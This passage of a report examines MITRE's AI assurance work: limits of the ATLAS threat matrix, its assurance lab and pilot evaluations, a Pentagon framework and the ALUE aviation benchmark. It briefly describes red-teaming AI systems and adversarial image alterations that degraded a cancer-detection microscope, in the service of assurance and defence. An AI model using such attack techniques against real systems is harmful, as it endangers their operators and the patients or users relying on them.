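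MITRE responded in September 2025 by labeling techniques according to the evidence behind them. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones have worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" ones have been used in a real attack. Users can now filter the matrix by these labels. This largely answers the complaint about demonstrations, but defenders still cannot tell from a "realized" label how often criminals have used a technique.

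The labels also do not indicate how much damage an attack could do. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites earlier criticism that ATLAS has no way to rank threats by priority or impact. An organization with a limited budget has to rank them itself. Cisco's report also criticizes ATLAS for not prescribing controls. ATLAS suggests mitigations but leaves each organization to decide which to require.

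ATLAS covers only part of AI assurance. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that ATLAS's focus on malicious attackers largely excludes unfair results and models that become less accurate as conditions change. These failures can matter more than attacks in everyday operation. MITRE's view of assurance includes fairness, reliability and safety as well as security, and in 2023 it widened its incident-sharing work to cover them, though the matrix still concerns attackers.

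A different weakness of incident sharing is that it depends on organizations choosing to report. A company may fear embarrassment or lawsuits, or may never notice an attack on its model. According to Liaghati and Baker, MITRE addresses the fear of exposure by accepting incidents under a data-sharing agreement, storing them in a protected database, and letting trusted members receive anonymized versions. These protections should encourage reporting, but they can't reveal attacks that nobody noticed. The reports can therefore show that an attack happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common such attacks are.

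## The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

MITRE opened the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab on March 25, 2024, to test AI systems for unreliable, unfair or unsafe behavior as well as for the attacks that ATLAS covers. MITRE does not name a funding source in its published accounts of the lab. Two later projects, an assurance framework for the Pentagon and a test of language models for aviation, list government contracts as their funding source.

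### What the lab offers

The lab is at MITRE's headquarters in McLean, Virginia, and evaluates AI systems for uses such as national security, healthcare and transportation. When it opened, federal agencies could use it immediately, and MITRE said private companies could do so "soon". Agencies could bring in a finished system or get help earlier, for example when writing requirements for a new one. The lab has room for 50 people on site, according to Digital Watch's *Mitre launches AI assurance and testing lab for US federal agencies*, and staff can rearrange it to imitate a particular workplace.

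To find risks, the lab's staff and the people responsible for a system work through a map of possible concerns. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) presents this map, which draws on about 50 existing documents, mainly the ten most comprehensive. It has 11 categories and 66 specific needs, some of which, such as transparency, appear in more than one category. A buyer who had thought only about accuracy might notice from the map that patients also need a way to give consent or challenge a decision.

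The lab also does red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Under MITRE's guide, the testers first learn about the system from its developers and plan an attack based on how real attackers behave. They then carry out the attack, report what happened and help the defenders strengthen the system. They can use ATLAS to choose techniques and MITRE's Caldera software to run some of them.

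The lab has a test environment for language models, SIREN (Secure Integrated Research Environment). It is mainly for applications that combine a model with other components, such as a search tool that finds documents for the model to use. If a benefits chatbot gave a wrong answer, for instance, it might have retrieved the wrong rule or misinterpreted the right one. SIREN includes methods for measuring retrieval and answers separately, which would help developers decide what to fix. It also has methods for detecting invented facts and generating test questions, along with sample applications that developers can adapt.

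Other experiments concern the people who use AI. Slides by MITRE (2024) describe two rooms equipped for observing people as they work with a system. Software records their on-screen actions and can give them questionnaires. Such experiments can reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss, such as users trusting an unreliable answer or ignoring a good one.

The lab's remaining tools include a searchable collection of test methods and past investigations, templates for assurance plans, and software that helps purchasing staff analyze vendors' responses. In 2024 the lab had access to MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, a computing cluster with 248 Nvidia H100 chips.

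### From finding risks to an assurance plan

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris et al., 2024) sets out a four-step process for the lab's work. The process is based on established risk management standards but also covers failures that make a system less useful without injuring anyone. It ranks risks by their effect on the system's particular job. For example, the risks of using a language model in a specific agency's work may not be well known even if the model's general weaknesses are.

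The process produces an AI assurance plan, a document that stays with the system throughout its life and changes as new risks appear. The plan has 13 components in three groups. One group assigns the assurance work and sets its schedule. Another describes the system, its testable requirements and its risks. The last explains how to keep the system safe and effective in use, including how to monitor it, approve changes and handle incidents.

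MITRE tried the process on a prototype hospital robot. It bought a general-purpose robot and programmed it to find a patient's room, confirm the patient's identity, measure vital signs with a camera and enter them in the medical record.

The team first discovers assurance needs by describing what the system is for, who will use it and how someone might misuse it. For the robot, this revealed concerns outside conventional safety analysis. Patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so wasting their time counted as a failure even if nobody was hurt.

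The team then uses expert judgment, earlier evidence and preliminary tests to estimate how severe and how likely each risk is, and prioritizes the risks accordingly. Two hazards stood out for the robot. It could mistake one patient for another, which would put vital signs in the wrong record and might lead to the wrong treatment. The team also considered it likely that the robot would get lost, which would delay care.

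Next, the team evaluates the risks. A full evaluation tests each component, the whole system, how people use it and how it performs in realistic conditions. Early in development, a paper mock-up may be enough, because the aim is to find problems rather than measure them precisely. The early evaluation of the robot supported the team's estimates, so the team redesigned the robot.

In the final step, managing risks, the team decides how to reduce, avoid or share each risk, records what remains and tests again. To prevent patient mix-ups, the robot's designers added several independent checks like those hospitals already use, such as scanning a wristband and confirming a name and date of birth. The robot would now record data for the wrong person only if several unlikely failures happened at once. To keep the robot from getting lost, the designers added a separate positioning system much like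 indoor GPS.

The team then repeated the process and found 58 risks in the completed robot, partly because the new components could fail in new ways. It ran tests with offline data, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants. Robbins and colleagues concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, although some components could still be improved.

The example shows that the process can change a design before a system reaches patients. It is weaker evidence that a hospital could keep the robot safe for years, because the team wrote procedures for monitoring and changes but did not put them into practice. MITRE also built the robot it was assessing, and its account includes no failure rates that others could use to check the conclusion.

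Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that the field as a whole lacks standards for deciding how serious a system's possible effects are and how much assurance it therefore needs. Two careful teams could follow the same process and disagree about whether the same system was safe enough to use.

### Published evaluations and current status

The robot was the subject of one of five pilot studies. The others examined a policy search tool, software that recommends courses of action, a biometric system and a microscope with built-in AI. Robbins and colleagues describe the pilots as quick, lightweight investigations, so they are not equivalent to a full certification.

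The clearest unfavorable result came from the microscope. A company had added AI to help doctors find cancer, with results displayed over the view of the sample. MITRE altered the images to imitate poor focus, uneven lighting, color distortion from lenses and dark edges. These changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE reported the risks to the company and suggested refining the product before clinical use.

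MITRE reviewed systems that check identity documents and found that the systems did not always capture usable images and matched faces less well for some demographic groups than for others. Falsified documents could also deceive them. MITRE suggested checking documents against an online database when security was especially important. MITRE's descriptions of the microscope and identity reviews also lack error rates, so they identify plausible problems but don't show how common they are.

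In one pilot, the developers had not captured enough specialist knowledge when they designed the system, which made its outputs less valid. Robbins and colleagues noted that no metric in an assurance knowledge base was likely to address such a problem.

MITRE wants the lab to be a model for others. A healthcare AI assurance lab based on MITRE's design opened at the University of Massachusetts on April 10, 2024, 16 days after the McLean lab. Work on it must have started before MITRE had much experience running its own.

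The lab appears to have remained active in 2026. MITRE's *AI Assurance*, an undated web page online in April 2026, describes it as leading the company's assurance work. MITRE's *Supercharging Government Innovation* (2026) also describes the Federal AI Sandbox as operating. MITRE and six other institutions contributed to *NIH AI Assurance Lab Pilot* (2026), which reports on trials at the National Institutes of Health and stresses that AI development took a lot of resources. The paper shows that MITRE was still involved in the field, but not that the McLean lab took part.

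### Who paid for the lab

Building the lab, developing its tools and evaluating systems are separate costs that could have different funders. MITRE comes closest to a funding statement in *AI Assurance* (2024), a summary of a conference it hosted, where it describes itself as "dedicating resources and working with its government sponsors" to advance AI assurance. This could mean internal research money, other overhead, sponsors' contracts or a combination.

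MITRE may have paid for the lab's construction itself. In May 2023 it called AI assurance "a corporate priority", which is consistent with that. But even if MITRE did pay, the money could have come from ordinary overhead rather than the IR&D program.

The tools are better candidates for internal research because they apply to many agencies' problems. Work on the method for finding risks began by 2023, before the lab opened. In its executive summary of the assurance process, also titled *AI Assurance* (2024), MITRE says it developed the tools but does not identify the budget. MITRE's main AI page lists the lab and independent research as separate items, but this is weak evidence of separate funding because other items on the list overlap.

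The evaluations are the most likely to have had outside funding, since an agency that asks for a test normally pays for it through its contract. But MITRE used the early ones to try out its own process and may have covered some of the cost. It is also unclear who paid for the microscope study. Defense rules normally keep MITRE from working for for-profit firms, so the customer may have been an agency rather than the microscope's maker.

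### The Pentagon framework

The best evidence that a sponsor took up MITRE's process is a framework for defense programs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that many of its concepts, including the assurance plan, align with MITRE's process. Ariel Kapusta, the author from MITRE, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on that process. Five of the other authors worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and one at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

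They organize assurance around claims that people must be confident in. The main claim is that the system, when used as intended, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers divide it into smaller claims and collect evidence for each. For the hospital robot, one smaller claim might be that it will not put measurements in the wrong patient's record, and tests of its identity checks would be evidence for this. The argument and evidence together form an assurance case.

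The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare:** The developers describe the system, define the claims and agree on what evidence reviewers will accept.
2. **Establish:** They test and improve the system until the responsible officials accept the assurance case.
3. **Maintain:** They monitor the system in use and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

Kapusta and colleagues want to bring together reviews that defense offices often conduct separately. Cybersecurity testers might look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither might notice that an adversarial patch, like those in APRICOT, could make the robot move dangerously. A shared assurance case should expose such gaps. It should also save time, because several reviewers could use the same test.

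The framework leaves each program to decide what levels of risk and performance are acceptable and which test methods to use. Kapusta and colleagues say it needs more detail before programs can apply it. The framework is therefore evidence of interest inside the Pentagon, but not of routine use.

The team developed the framework "in part using contract funds", according to its acknowledgements. A government contract paid for some of the adaptation, but the source of the remaining funding is unclear. The framework clearly grew from MITRE's earlier process, but MITRE has not said who paid for that process, so the framework is not a documented transition from the IR&D program.

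### ALUE: testing language models for aerospace

In September 2025, MITRE (2025) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE), free software for testing how well language models handle aviation text. Airlines and researchers can run it on their own computers with their own data. MITRE's announcement features its aviation FFRDC and does not mention the McLean lab.

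MITRE's *ALUE*, the project's code page, includes four main types of task.

| Task | What the model does | How ALUE scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answers questions from an aviation exam | Share of correct answers |
| Extraction | Finds an exact detail, such as an aircraft's tail number | Exact match or overlap with the correct text |
| Answering from documents | Uses retrieved passages to answer a question | Quality of the retrieved passages and correctness of the answer |
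| Summarization | Condenses an account of a flight | Accuracy and completeness of its claims |

The research paper behind ALUE also covers identifying hazards, judging the sentiment of a text and labeling words in air traffic control messages.

A second language model scores each summary by breaking it into separate claims and judging them. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the expected claims that it includes. If a summary makes four claims, three of them are correct, and those three cover half of the six expected claims, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.5. The combined score, F1, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6.

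This method can recognize a correct summary even when its wording differs from the reference, but the judging model can make mistakes. MITRE recommends using a separate model as the judge to reduce bias, although some of its introductory examples use the same model to write and grade the answers.

MITRE's main finding is that clear instructions and worked examples significantly improved models' performance. Without them, general-purpose models struggled and often gave long or badly organized answers. Some of the improvement may reflect better formatting instead of better knowledge of aviation. For instance, a model that put the right tail number in a full sentence could fail an exact-match test even though a person would accept its answer.

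*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), a separate benchmark of aviation knowledge, tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions, mostly about airport ground operations and regulations. In June 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7 percent, compared with roughly 95 percent for aviation professionals in an informal quiz. The models did worst on US regulations, though Brooker and Hughes found some apparent errors were mistakes in their own answer key. They describe ALUE as complementary because it focuses on the national airspace system and air traffic management.

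MITRE plans to make ALUE harder by adding tasks that require models to read airspace boundaries from charts and find the right flap and thrust settings in aircraft manuals. These tasks would be closer to practical aviation work than extracting a tail number, and mistakes could have more serious consequences.

ALUE's funding is better documented than the lab's. According to its copyright notice, MITRE produced it for the US government under a numbered contract subject to FAA rules. *AviationGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for aviation and a possible forerunner of ALUE, credits the IR&D program as its sponsor. It also thanks Eugene Mangortey and Shuo Chen, who later co-wrote the ALUE paper. MITRE may have gained useful experience through the program, but neither the credit nor the shared staff shows that ALUE grew out of *AviationGPT*.

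### How independent is MITRE's advice?

When the lab opened, MITRE senior vice president Cedric Sims said it would provide "objective, independent analysis" of AI systems. MITRE also encourages the government to spend more on AI assurance, a field in which MITRE itself works.

On June 6, 2024, MITRE hosted an AI assurance summit for more than 150 people from over 20 government agencies. According to MITRE's summary, the 13 government experts who spoke agreed that agencies should assess particular uses of AI instead of models alone and match the cost of assurance to the risk. Panelists also wanted a national network of assurance labs in which FFRDCs would play a critical role. These views came from officials, but the summit provides limited independent support for MITRE's position because MITRE organized it and wrote the summary, which does not attribute the views to named speakers.

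MITRE made similar recommendations in May 2025, when the White House science office asked for comments on its plan for federal AI research. MITRE (2025) urged the government to prioritize AI assurance research and establish a network of labs for different sectors. The four research goals it proposed were the steps of its own process. It also suggested that FFRDCs and national laboratories could help bring government, industry and universities together on major research problems. MITRE would be an obvious candidate for some of that work.

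MITRE's legal position provides some protection against bias. As a not-for-profit company, it has no shareholders, and because its FFRDCs may not compete with industry, it has little reason to favor its own product over a vendor's. Its critical report on the microscope suggests that it is willing to give a company unfavorable findings. MITRE also publishes its process and ALUE's code, which lets other organizations use and criticize its methods.

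A not-for-profit still needs revenue, and nearly all of MITRE's comes from the government. More federal spending on assurance could support MITRE's staff and labs, which matters after the layoffs of 2025. The government should therefore also hear from experts who would not benefit from the spending, though MITRE's financial interest does not make its advice wrong.

MITRE is therefore more independent of AI vendors than of the agencies that pay it. Its claim to independence is weaker when it assesses a sponsor's own system than when it tests a commercial product. Outsiders could better judge its work if they had full evaluation reports that included test results and named the funder.
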